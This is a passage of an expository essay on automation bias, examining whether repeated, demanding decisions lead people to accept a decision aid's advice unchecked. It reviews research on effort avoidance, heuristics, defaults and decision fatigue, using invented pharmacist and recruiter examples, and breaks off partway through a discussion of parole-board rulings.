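# Why repeated, demanding decisions lead people to accept a decision aid's advice unchecked

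## The claim and the terms it needs

Automation bias is the use of an automated system's output in place of one's own search for information, which leads to errors when the output is wrong. It arises with decision aids, which are systems that give an alert or a recommendation but leave the final decision to the user. Examples include a prescribing program that warns of a dangerous dose, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and a hiring tool that scores job applicants for a recruiter. People sometimes accept a wrong recommendation even though they had the means to notice the error. Researchers have offered several explanations. One, based on mental effort, is that people who make many demanding decisions in a row fall back on quick rules, and when an aid is present, the quickest rule is to accept what it recommends.

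Versions of this explanation are common in writing on AI and medicine. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* links errors to the limited attention of people who rely too much on decision support, particularly in repetitive tasks or under pressure. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of AI language models in infectious-disease consultation, people take the "cognitive path of least resistance", which often means accepting a system's output at face value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls people's preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. The explanation contains four claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

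### The four premises

1. Demanding decisions cost effort.
2. Under load, and over many repetitions, people turn to simpler rules.
3. When an aid recommends an answer, the simplest rule is to accept it.
4. Because the aid is imperfect, acceptance without checking produces errors that the user could have avoided.

Premises 1 and 2 would apply even without computers. A recruiter with many applications to read may start to reject every letter that contains a spelling mistake. This is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information.

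Premise 3 concerns the decision aid, which supplies a heuristic so that the user does not have to think of one. In many programs the recommendation is also the default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing or merely confirms. If the software fills in a dose and the pharmacist only has to click "approve", accepting the dose saves both thought and typing. But an alert that interrupts the user to recommend a change takes more work to follow than to dismiss, so a user who wants to save effort will dismiss it. Premise 3 therefore holds for some products and not others, depending on how they present their advice.

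In premise 4, checking means comparing an aid's output with independent information before deciding. A user could have avoided an error only if they had access to that information and the skill to interpret it. A pharmacist who cannot see a patient's kidney results cannot catch an error in a dose calculated without them, so that error would not count as avoidable.

People might accept advice because they trust the aid or because they gain nothing by examining it. Either reason could lead to the errors in premise 4, even if premises 1 and 2 were false. An experiment in which people follow wrong advice therefore supports premise 4 but does not test premises 1 and 2.

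### From the cockpit to the "cognitive miser"

The idea came out of aviation. By the 1990s, flight management computers flew the aircraft, calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended or carried out decisions. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how this affected flight crews, in work connected to NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) credit Mosier's group with coining "automation bias" in a study of pilots in simulated flight. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes one such study, in which professional pilots flew scenarios with opportunities for automation-related errors.

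Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, defined automation bias as the errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot who sees an engine warning and shuts the engine down without reading its gauges has used the warning as a replacement for the other evidence, rather than as an addition to it.

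The word "heuristic" came from psychology, where researchers had long studied the shortcuts people use in judgment. Social psychologists had called people who use mental effort sparingly "cognitive misers." As Skitka said in an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), "People like to take short cuts." *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five studies, compares relying on an aid with using any other decision heuristic. Both will lead to errors if people do them indiscriminately.

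The 1996 definition covers premises 3 and 4, and the idea of the cognitive miser underlies premise 1. Neither involves load or repetition. A well-rested pilot who obeys one false warning on the first flight of the day fits the definition. The claim that people do this more when they are busy, or after many decisions, goes beyond both ideas and needs its own support.

Later authors have defined automation bias in slightly different ways. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quote a longer wording from Mosier's group in which the bias is the tendency itself and the errors are its result. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it more broadly as a tendency to "over-rely on an automated system". A user who never checks an aid that happens to be flawless shows strong automation bias if the term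 refers to the tendency, but none if it refers to errors. To identify the bias under the broader definition, one must first decide how much reliance would have been right. In the sense given at the start of this section, which stays close to Mosier's, the aid's output replaces seeking and weighing the other information available, and errors follow when the aid is wrong.

Those errors come in two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice although contrary information was available, as when a pharmacist changes a correct dose because of a mistaken alert. Alberdi and colleagues connect these forms with two terms from Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting because a warning system gives a warning,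 and reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors. The distinction is useful because a person may readily obey alarms but be reluctant to trust their absence, or the reverse.

### Load and repetition

Premise 2 involves both load and repetition, which are easy to confuse. Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) at a given moment. A pharmacist who reads a prescription while answering the telephone is under high load, even if it is the first prescription of the morning. Repetition refers to the similar decisions a person has already made. If the same pharmacist reads the 180th prescription in a silent room with nothing else to do, the load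 is modest despite the repetition.

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions leads to less effortful or worse decisions afterwards. Repetition also gives people practice, so the task takes less effort, and lets them learn how good the aid is. After 100 correct recommendations, a user has some reason to expect the next to be correct, and so may check less without being tired. A fall in checking over the course of a day is therefore consistent with fatigue but does not establish that fatigue caused it.

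Summaries of the research do not always separate these causes. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users of an imperfect system are least likely to catch its errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The first condition concerns what users have learned about the aid, the second is load, and the third may involve fatigue. Each would call for a different remedy, since reducing the number of simultaneous tasks would not help a user who has come to trust the system.

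### Automation bias and automation complacency

The same passage uses the term automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than one should and so missing its failures. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how a person decides. For example, if a program screens all incoming orders in the background, a pharmacist who gradually stops looking at the orders themselves has become complacent. A pharmacist who opens an order and approves the recommended dose without checking the patient's record shows automation bias if the dose is wrong. The two overlap in omission errors, because a person who has stopped monitoring will also miss problems the aid fails to flag.

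Researchers at first treated complacency and automation bias separately. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combined them in one model based on attention. In that model, complacency occurs when operators handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The model also links automation bias to errors of both omission and commission when decision aids are imperfect.

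Alberdi and colleagues object that the word "complacency" implies a judgment of the user, and they cite Neville Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who hold that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to save mental resources for other work. This is close to the four-premise argument, which requires only that effort is scarce and that checking uses some of it, not that users are content or place too much faith in the aid. In their own research on mammogram reading, Alberdi and colleagues found effects of this kind among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

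The same paper contains a warning about premise 4. An aid can make its user's decisions worse even if the user never accepts its advice. If the software marks many harmless areas on a mammogram, the reader must take time to dismiss each one and may have too little time left to search the rest of the image. A missed cancer would then look like an omission error, but the extra work created by the aid would have caused it.

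### An example: 200 prescriptions

This example uses invented numbers to make the premises easier to compare. A pharmacist reviews 200 prescriptions in a day with an aid that gives the right recommendation 97% of the time, so about 6 recommendations are wrong. Each check takes 2 minutes and some effort. A check catches 90% of wrong advice and, for simplicity, never leads the pharmacist to reject right advice. Without the aid, the pharmacist would make an error on 10% of the prescriptions, or 20.

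| What the pharmacist does | Checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected errors | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the aid | – | – | 20 | – |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| Checks the first 50, then one in five | 80 | 160 | 3.8 | 98.9% |
| Checks everything | 200 | 400 | 0.6 | 97.3% |

In the third row, the pharmacist checks 50 prescriptions and then 30 of the remaining 150, which makes 80, or 40% of the total. If wrong advice is spread evenly over the day, 2.4 of the 6 wrong recommendations are among the prescriptions checked. The pharmacist catches 90% of those, about 2.2, and the other 3.8 get through.

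Accepting all of the aid's advice helps a great deal, cutting the pharmacist's errors from 20 to 6, but it also produces errors that the pharmacist could have avoided. If the pharmacist's own mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, the pharmacist working alone would have got, on average, 5.4 of the 6 prescriptions with wrong advice right. The aid therefore removes 19.4 of the old errors and adds 5.4 new ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing with computer alerts, found both effects. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, but participants also acted on incorrect alerts and missed problems that had raised no alert.

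Overreliance means following an aid more than would give the best results, and underuse means following it less than that. Alberdi and colleagues use the older terms misuse and disuse. A pharmacist who ignored this aid altogether would be underusing it, and would make 14 more errors than one who accepted its advice blindly. Whether blind acceptance is overreliance depends on how serious an error is and on what else the pharmacist could do with 400 minutes, most of a working day.

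In the third row, 0.3% of the first 50 prescriptions end in an error, and about 2.5% of the later ones do, roughly eight times the rate. The pharmacist could have chosen this plan before starting work and followed it without tiring, so an observer can't infer fatigue from the results alone.

### A high acceptance rate is not yet a bias

The last column of the table shows why the share of advice that people accept is a poor measure of automation bias. The pharmacist who checks everything accepts 97.3% of recommendations, and the one who checks nothing accepts 100%. The gap is small because most of the recommendations are correct. The two pharmacists differ in how they handle the 6 wrong ones, since the first accepts a tenth of them and the second accepts them all. A study that aims to detect automation bias therefore has to include wrong advice and count how often people accept it.

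One way to measure automation bias is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the aid's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, takes this method from an earlier review because the method separates automation bias from other errors of judgment. But it requires a first judgment to compare with the final one, and the user in premise 3 may never have formed one. For example, it would not count someone who accepts a wrong dose without looking at the prescription.

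Calling the behaviour a bias requires a standard to judge it against. Skitka herself asks to what extent automation bias "is in fact, a bias". In her simulator studies, participants knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges made an error by any standard. For her later studies, she wrote scenarios that stated the reliability of both sources, at 99%, 80% or 50%, so participants knew both figures when they chose. Most workplaces don't provide such figures. A user may follow the aid because experience suggests that it is usually more accurate, and that belief can be sensible even when the advice is wrong in a particular case.

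### Which premises are in dispute

Premise 1 is the least controversial, although psychologists disagree about what makes mental effort a burden. Premise 2 combines a claim about load with a claim about repetition. The claim about repetition is more contested and rests largely on decision fatigue. The claim about load is also unsettled for decision aids. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that theory predicts more reliance on automation under time pressure, because pressure adds to load, but calls the actual role of time constraints ambiguous.

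Most of the argument concerns premise 3. People may accept advice because it has usually been right or because they have no reason to care about the outcome, rather than because they are tired. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) raises the second possibility about the experiments, many of which used online workers who wanted to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. If that is the main reason participants accepted the advice, the results reflect poor incentives more than fatigue.

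Supporters and critics of premise 4 agree that imperfect aids lead to some errors. They disagree about how many of those errors come from accepting the aid's advice, and how many of the errors that do come from acceptance a reasonable person would have taken the time to prevent.

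## Why effort leads people to simpler rules

A common starting point for premise 1 is the effort-accuracy account, which the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed in the 1980s. Their 1993 book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, presents it in the third chapter, *Deciding how to decide*. On this account, people choose among several decision strategies by weighing how accurate each is likely to be against how much effort it takes. Someone looking for a flat could compare every feature of every flat on the market or take the cheapest one near work. The full comparison is more likely to find the best flat, but it might take a week.

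### Counting mental operations

Comparing strategies in this way requires a unit of effort. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, divided decisions into small mental operations, such as reading a number into memory or multiplying, adding or comparing two numbers. A strategy's effort is the number of operations it needs for a given choice.

Suppose a recruiter has to choose one of 4 applicants, each scored on 5 attributes, and each attribute has a weight for its importance. To weigh everything, the recruiter reads the 5 weights and an applicant's 5 scores, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds up the products. That takes 10 readings, 5 multiplications and 4 additions per applicant, or 40, 20 and 16 for all 4 applicants. Comparing each new total with the best so far adds 3 comparisons, which makes 79 operations.

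The recruiter could instead decide by the most important attribute alone. Finding that attribute takes 5 readings and 4 comparisons of the weights. Finding the applicant with the highest score on it takes 4 more readings and 3 more comparisons, for a total of 16. If a hiring tool displays a recommendation, the recruiter can accept it after a single reading.

| Rule | Readings | Multiplications | Additions | Comparisons | Total | Total with 8 applicants |
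|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 40 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 79 | 159 |
| Add up the scores, ignoring the weights | 20 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 39 | 79 |
| Decide by the most important attribute | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 24 |
| Accept the displayed recommendation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With twice as many applicants, weighing everything takes about twice as many operations, while accepting the recommendation still takes one. But the aid does not reduce the work of a thorough check. To find out whether the recommended applicant is the best of the four, the recruiter must read the recommendation, carry out all 79 operations and compare the results, for a total of 81. Checking only whether the recommended applicant leads on the most important attribute takes 18.

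Bettman and his co-authors tested whether such counts predict how long choices take and how effortful they feel. They trained seven adults to apply six strategies exactly, then had each person use every strategy for 20 choices among fictional job candidates. The candidates' scores stayed hidden until the participant pointed at them with a mouse, so the researchers could confirm that everyone looked them up in the prescribed order. Choices took 17 seconds on average with two candidates and 58 seconds with six, and participants rated the larger problems as more effortful. A model that gave each type of operation its own weight predicted both the times and the ratings well.

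The figure of 79 is only a rough guide, because seven people is a small sample and the simple total counts a multiplication as no harder than reading a score. It may understate the difficulty, since Bettman and colleagues found in pilot tests that problems with more than four attributes were extremely hard for participants, particularly when they had to weigh everything. Few recruiters would attempt the full calculation in their heads.

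### What a simpler rule gives up

A simple rule can choose nearly as well as weighing all the information, with much less effort, if it suits the problem. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used a computer simulation to apply ten rules to thousands of randomly generated choices. They scored each rule on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always choosing the option that full weighing would choose. When the attributes differed widely in importance, deciding by the most important one scored about 0.90 and took about 40% of the effort of full weighing. When the attributes were closer in importance, adding up each option's attribute values without weighting them did well, scoring 0.89 with about half the effort in one group of problems.

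No simple rule did well on every problem. Some did fairly well when the choices included options that were worse than another in every respect, but very poorly once the researchers removed those options. A person who wants good results for little effort therefore has to change rules as the problem changes.

Payne and his co-authors also simulated time pressure by capping the number of operations. Under the tightest cap, 50 operations, the accuracy of full weighing fell from 1.0 to about 0.2 in one group of problems, because time ran out before it had reached all the options. Elimination by aspects discards every option below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then on the next, and so on. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four groups of problems. This matters for premise 2, since a person who turns to a simpler rule under a deadline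 may decide better than one who tries to be thorough and does not finish.

In two further experiments, Payne and colleagues recorded which information people looked up as they chose. Participants changed their methods depending on the problem and the time available, mostly toward methods that had been efficient in the simulation.

A weak point in the account is how people learn how accurate a rule is. They feel effort immediately, but they may discover an error much later or never. A recruiter rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. People with so little evidence of accuracy can still compare strategies by effort, so they will tend to favour the easier one.

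Other psychologists doubt that decisions proceed in steps, citing evidence that people can combine many cues quickly and with little effort, much as they recognise a face. An experienced pharmacist may see at once that a dose looks wrong for an elderly patient, without multiplying anything. The gap between judging the dose and accepting the aid's advice could then be far smaller than 79 to 1, and the pharmacist would be less tempted to accept the advice unchecked.

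### Evidence that people avoid mental demand

The operation count matters only if people prefer to do less mental work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) noted in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* that researchers had assumed this preference for decades without testing it directly. To test it, Kool and colleagues designed demand selection tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between two courses of action that require different amounts of thought.

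In the first experiment, 43 people made 500 choices between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number, and participants judged either whether it was below five or whether it was even, depending on the card's colour. In one deck the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so participants mostly repeated the same task. In the other it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to keep switching. Nobody told them about the difference. They chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

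Kool and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Participants could not have been trying to finish early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose. They were also not only avoiding mistakes, since fourteen people who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people who said afterwards that they had never noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one on 71% of trials.

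The preference also appeared in mental arithmetic. Given a choice between subtractions that required carrying a digit and ones that did not, participants chose the easier kind 73% of the time. In another experiment, participants could either fill or clear a board of coloured pieces, and a sudden jump in the number of pieces sometimes made the opposite goal quicker to reach. They kept to the slower goal in 43% of these cases, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon. Some people will therefore take extra time to avoid a mental switch, which suggests that time is only part of what makes checking advice burdensome.

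Later research has repeated the main result with larger samples and different tasks. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the less demanding option 65% of the time. The figure was 87% in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where participants could follow a colour cue instead of judging which items on a display were more numerous. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* reports that some participants notice the difference in demand, with some evidence that they then avoid effort more.

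Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured in money how much less participants valued a reward when it required mental effort. The reduction depended on the load of the task and the size of the reward, and it varied with people's age and how much they tended to engage in thinking.

These experiments support a modest form of premise 1, that people lean towards the easier option when nothing else separates the two. In Kool's first experiment, about a third of the choices still went to the harder deck. The tasks were trivial and wrong answers had no consequences, whereas a pharmacist who skips a check may harm a patient. The experiments alone therefore cannot show how often effort would determine people's choices at work.

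### Why effort feels costly

Reading a patient's record can feel like work, even though it burns hardly more energy than staring at the wall. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) attributes this feeling to the other things the mind could be doing. Certain mental processes, such as holding information in working memory, can serve only a few tasks at a time. Using them for one task means giving up their next-best use, which economists call an opportunity cost. On this view, people experience that opportunity cost as effort, which leads them to put less attention into the current task. The paper offers this as an alternative to the idea that mental work drains a physical resource.

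The next-best use can be unimportant. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, describes daydreaming as one of the model's examples, because it is always available and immediately rewarding. Hard tasks leave less room for daydreaming than easy ones do, so people give up more by doing them. The model also predicts that people will reduce their effort as a task goes on if the reward stays the same, which would look like fatigue even though no mental resource had run out.

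Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, start from a different question, which is how the brain decides where to direct attention and how strongly. They propose that a region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex estimates a net value for each possible "control signal". A control signal has an identity, meaning the task it supports, and an intensity, meaning how much attention goes into that task. The formula is:

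EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The expected value of control (EVC) is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the current situation and the control applied, minus the cost of that control. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward and the discounted value of what the person can do afterwards. The cost rises with the intensity of the control. According to the theory, people apply the control signal with the highest EVC, which is often weaker than the strongest they could manage.

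An invented example shows how this works. A recruiter can read an application in three ways, and a wrong judgement is worth nothing.

| How the recruiter reads | Chance of a right judgement | Cost of control | EVC if a right judgement is worth 10 | EVC if it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims | 60% | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Reads normally | 80% | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| Reads closely | 90% | 3 | 6 | 24 |

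At the lower stakes, normal reading is best because the extra accuracy of close reading is not worth the extra effort. When a right judgement is worth three times as much, close reading becomes the best choice, so higher stakes lead to more effort. The opportunity-cost model also predicts this, as long as the stakes rise for the current task. If they rise for another task the person could be doing, effort on the current one should fall.

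The two theories differ more when a second task is added. In the opportunity-cost model, a valuable second task raises the cost of the first, which should then feel harder and receive less attention even if it has not changed. A worthless second task should make little difference. In the formula above, however, the cost depends only on the control signal, so a second task matters by changing the probabilities and competing for control. Suppose the recruiter has to take a telephone call while reading, and the chances of a right judgement drop to 50%, 55% and 60%. At stakes of 10, the values become 5, 4.5 and 3, so skimming is now best. If the chances instead drop to 30%, 50% and 80%, the values are 3, 4 and 5, and the recruiter should read more closely than before. The theory therefore predicts that people will give up careful reading when it no longer improves accuracy much, so load will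 not always lead to simpler rules.

In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) varied both the reward for good performance and how much performance determined the reward. Participants exerted more cognitive control when the reward was larger and when their effort had more influence on it. The result also applies to decision aids. A user who believes that checking would catch few of the aid's errors has little reason to check, however serious an error would be.

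Some philosophers and psychologists reject both explanations of the feeling. *When do we experience effort?*, published in 2026, claims there are decisive objections to any account that treats effort as a signal of costs. Premise 1 can be true even if those objections are right, because it concerns what people do to avoid demanding tasks, and the experiments measured this without relying on any theory of how effort feels.

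### Heuristics as errors and as good economy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described how people judge probabilities with a few simple rules, or heuristics, that are generally useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. For example, people may judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and so overestimate how often vivid events happen. Research in this tradition compares judgments with the rules of probability and logic, and treats departures from those rules as biases. The term "automation bias" applies the same approach to people's use of computers.

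Herbert Simon had taken a more forgiving view in the 1950s. He argued that in most real choices people lack the time, information and mental capacity to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. Someone following his satisficing rule considers options one at a time and accepts the first that meets a minimum standard on everything that matters. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues went further in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999). They showed that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, because a complex rule may fit patterns that arose by chance in past cases and do not recur. In their view, how good a heuristic is depends on the environment in which someone uses it.

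Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made this idea more precise in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They ask which strategy would give a person with limited time and mental capacity the best result once the time and effort of thinking are counted against it. A person who uses that strategy is rational in their sense, even if it sometimes leads to errors that someone without those limits would avoid.

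Both sides can agree that a recruiter who accepts every recommendation will sometimes choose the wrong applicant, but they disagree about whether this is a fault in the recruiter's reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman take the pattern of errors as evidence of a bias. Lieder and Griffiths would first need to know how useful the recruiter's attention was elsewhere, because the errors might be acceptable if that attention was put to better use.

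The rule "accept what the tool recommends" differs from most heuristics because its accuracy can change without any visible sign, for example after a software update or when the tool is used on a new group of applicants. A tenant who follows the rule "take the cheapest flat near work" can observe the housing market, which determines how well that rule works. The defence of heuristics as well suited to their environment assumes that people can learn when the environment has changed, which is harder when they cannot see the basis for a recommendation.

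### People who seek effort

One objection to premise 1 is that people choose to do crosswords and climb mountains. *The Effort Paradox* (2018), by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola, argues that people tend to avoid effort but also value it, sometimes for its own sake, and that they may value a result more because they worked for it. People also differ in how much they enjoy mental effort. In 1982, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking.

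The experiments give the objection some support. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted tasks to each person's skill and offered two levels of difficulty. When the levels were fairly close, participants were largely indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easy task, but some chose the difficult one at times, particularly when the reward rose. The extent to which the difficult task slowed people down predicted this effect, so part of the apparent preference for effort may reflect differences in how hard the task was for each person.

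Some people who appear to seek effort choose the harder option for other reasons. In the first two experiments by Kool and his co-authors, 6 of 67 people chose it more than about 63% of the time. The researchers suspected that these six liked a particular colour or side of the screen, so in the next experiment they changed the appearance and position of the options from one run to the next. None of the 37 participants then showed so strong a preference for the harder option. If the earlier proportion had still held, the chance of finding nobody would have been about 3%. In the sample of 811, people with higher IQs avoided demand slightly more than people with lower IQs.

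The psychologist Gordon Allport allowed for exceptions in 1954, in a passage that Kool and his co-authors quote: "effort, except in the area of our most intense interests, is disagreeable." A radiologist, for example, may enjoy a puzzling scan and study it for longer than necessary, whatever the software recommends, but is unlikely to feel that way about the fortieth normal scan of the morning. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for routine cases, which make up most of the work in jobs like this and in which a rare error by the aid is easiest to miss.

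### Why the default is the cheapest rule

Keeping a preselected option requires no operations, one fewer than accepting a recommendation. Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults.

Keeping the default saves people the physical effort of changing it and the mental effort of choosing something else. People also see a default as an endorsement because they assume that whoever set it had a reason. An employee may keep the pension plan that the employer preselected because it looks like the employer's advice. Finally, people use the default as the reference point for judging the alternatives. Anything they would give up by leaving it feels like a loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. An employee considering a different plan may think more about the guarantee they would lose than the higher return they would gain.

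*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). On a standard conversion, that would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. The effect varied widely between studies. Most found that the default attracted people, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when the default worked as an endorsement or appeared to be the status quo.

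Jachimowicz and his co-authors did not find that saving effort explained the variation. This is a problem for a purely effort-based explanation of automation bias, since it suggests that people often keep a default because of what they think it means. The evidence is indirect, though. In many default studies, people can choose the alternative by ticking a box, so keeping the default saves little physical effort, whereas a pharmacist who changes a pre-filled dose has to work out a new one.

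Altinger and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) found that physicians were no more likely to keep an existing treatment when offered more alternatives. If effort drives people to the default, they should choose it more often as alternatives are added, since weighing 8 options takes about twice as many operations as weighing 4, while keeping the default takes no more than before. Professionals who decide about treatments in their own field may not need to work through the options one by one. The finding does not rule out a default effect with decision aids, where the default is an option preselected by software and not an existing treatment, but it is a reason not to assume that results from consumers and students will hold for experts.

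### When a recommendation becomes a default

A recommendation is only advice if the user has to take the same action whether or not they follow it. For example, a hiring tool might show its preferred applicant in a side panel next to an empty field. The recruiter must type a name either way, so following the advice saves thought but no typing. The advice may still work as an endorsement.

Small changes to the screen turn the same advice into a default:

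- **A pre-filled field.** If the tool has already entered the name, it takes effect unless the recruiter deletes it. The recommended applicant is now also the reference point, and the recruiter is likely to look for reasons to replace that person instead of considering all four afresh.
- **One click to accept.** An "approve" button lets the recruiter confirm without opening a single application, while choosing someone else may take several screens.
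- **A written reason for overriding.** If the recruiter must justify a different choice but not an acceptance, disagreement costs additional work and leaves a record that a manager may question later.

Requiring recruiters to give a reason when they disagree with the tool makes disagreeing more work, even for a recruiter who has already done the checking and knows that the tool is wrong. If that recruiter accepted the tool's advice, it would not show that they had failed to think. The requirement does not create a default by itself, since the recruiter might still have to enter a name in every case.

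Premise 3 is strongest for pre-filled recommendations that users can confirm with one click, whether or not people also accept defaults more readily late in a long series of choices. It is weaker for advice shown beside an empty field, where users who follow a wrong recommendation may do so because they trust it more than their own judgment. An experiment that shows advice only beside an empty field can test whether people follow it, but will probably understate how much saved effort contributes to acceptance in software with pre-filled answers.

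## Whether people decide differently after many decisions

Premise 2 includes the claim that repetition alone pushes people to simpler rules. If it is true, a pharmacist will check less on the 180th prescription of the day than on the 10th, even if the two are equally difficult and nothing else competes for attention. This hypothesis is called decision fatigue, and writers often fail to distinguish three claims about it. The broadest is that people's choices change over a long series of decisions. A narrower claim is that people shift towards whichever option takes the least effort. The third, the theory of ego depletion, is that the shift happens because each decision drains a limited mental resource. Evidence of a change does not establish its direction or its cause, because much besides the decider changes over a working day, including who comes in and how long it is until lunch.

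### Buyers of suits and cars

*Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010), a study of shoppers, comes closest to the idea that tired people accept whatever someone suggests to them. In three field experiments, customers designed a suit or a car by choosing one attribute at a time. The seller suggested a default for each one. Only the order of the attributes varied. Some customers began with the attributes that had the most options and ended with those that had the fewest, and others did the reverse.

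Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car comes in 60 colours, with 25 engines, 10 kinds of wheel and 4 kinds of mirror. A customer who starts with the colours may have looked at 95 options before reaching the mirrors, while one who starts with the mirrors has looked at none. The order of choices affected the design of the suits, and both the design and the price of the cars, because it changed how often customers accepted the default. This happened even though the order should not affect what customers want, and they could go back and change any choice. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) report in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that German car buyers accepted the default more often later in the sequence, particularly after choices between many alternatives.

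An earlier conference paper on these experiments, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), attributes the effect to mental depletion. It assumes that people work out how much they would like an option when they are choosing, and tend to take one that passes some minimum. It also assumes that this uses up a limited mental resource, and that people are short-sighted about the resource, so they treat each choice almost as if it were the last and use too much of it on the early ones. On this account, customers who begin with 60 colours have little left for the mirrors, and accept the suggested mirror even though comparing four would normally be easy. Those who begin with the mirrors should show little depletion even when they reach the colours. A seller could profit by presenting the long lists first and making expensive options the default in later choices.

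The researchers controlled the order and the choices had financial consequences, so this is good evidence that earlier choices affect how readily people accept a default. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because both groups made the same number of decisions and differed in how many options the early ones involved. A pharmacist's first 50 prescriptions are usually no more complicated than the next 50. Depletion is also an inference, because customers who were not tired could show the same pattern. A customer who begins with four mirrors can look at all of them and may go on searching thoroughly, while one who begins with 60 colours may learn at once to rely on suggestions.

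Figl, Zollitsch and Lehrer (2021), in *Digital Nudging towards Acceptance of Defaults in Product Configuration*, tested the order effect in a randomised experiment with 596 participants. Those who began with the longest lists again chose more defaults. But they also found the choices less difficult and were more satisfied with them, which one would not expect of exhausted people. Figl and colleagues suggest that the easy choices at the end shaped participants' overall impression and made them less sceptical of the defaults, so they did not notice the depletion. However, lower scepticism could raise acceptance without any depletion.

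In both studies the choice was largely a matter of taste. Keeping the default mirror isn't a mistake in the way that keeping a wrong dose is, so a customer has less reason than a pharmacist to resist the easier option.

### Judges before and after lunch

The best-known field evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The share fell to almost zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

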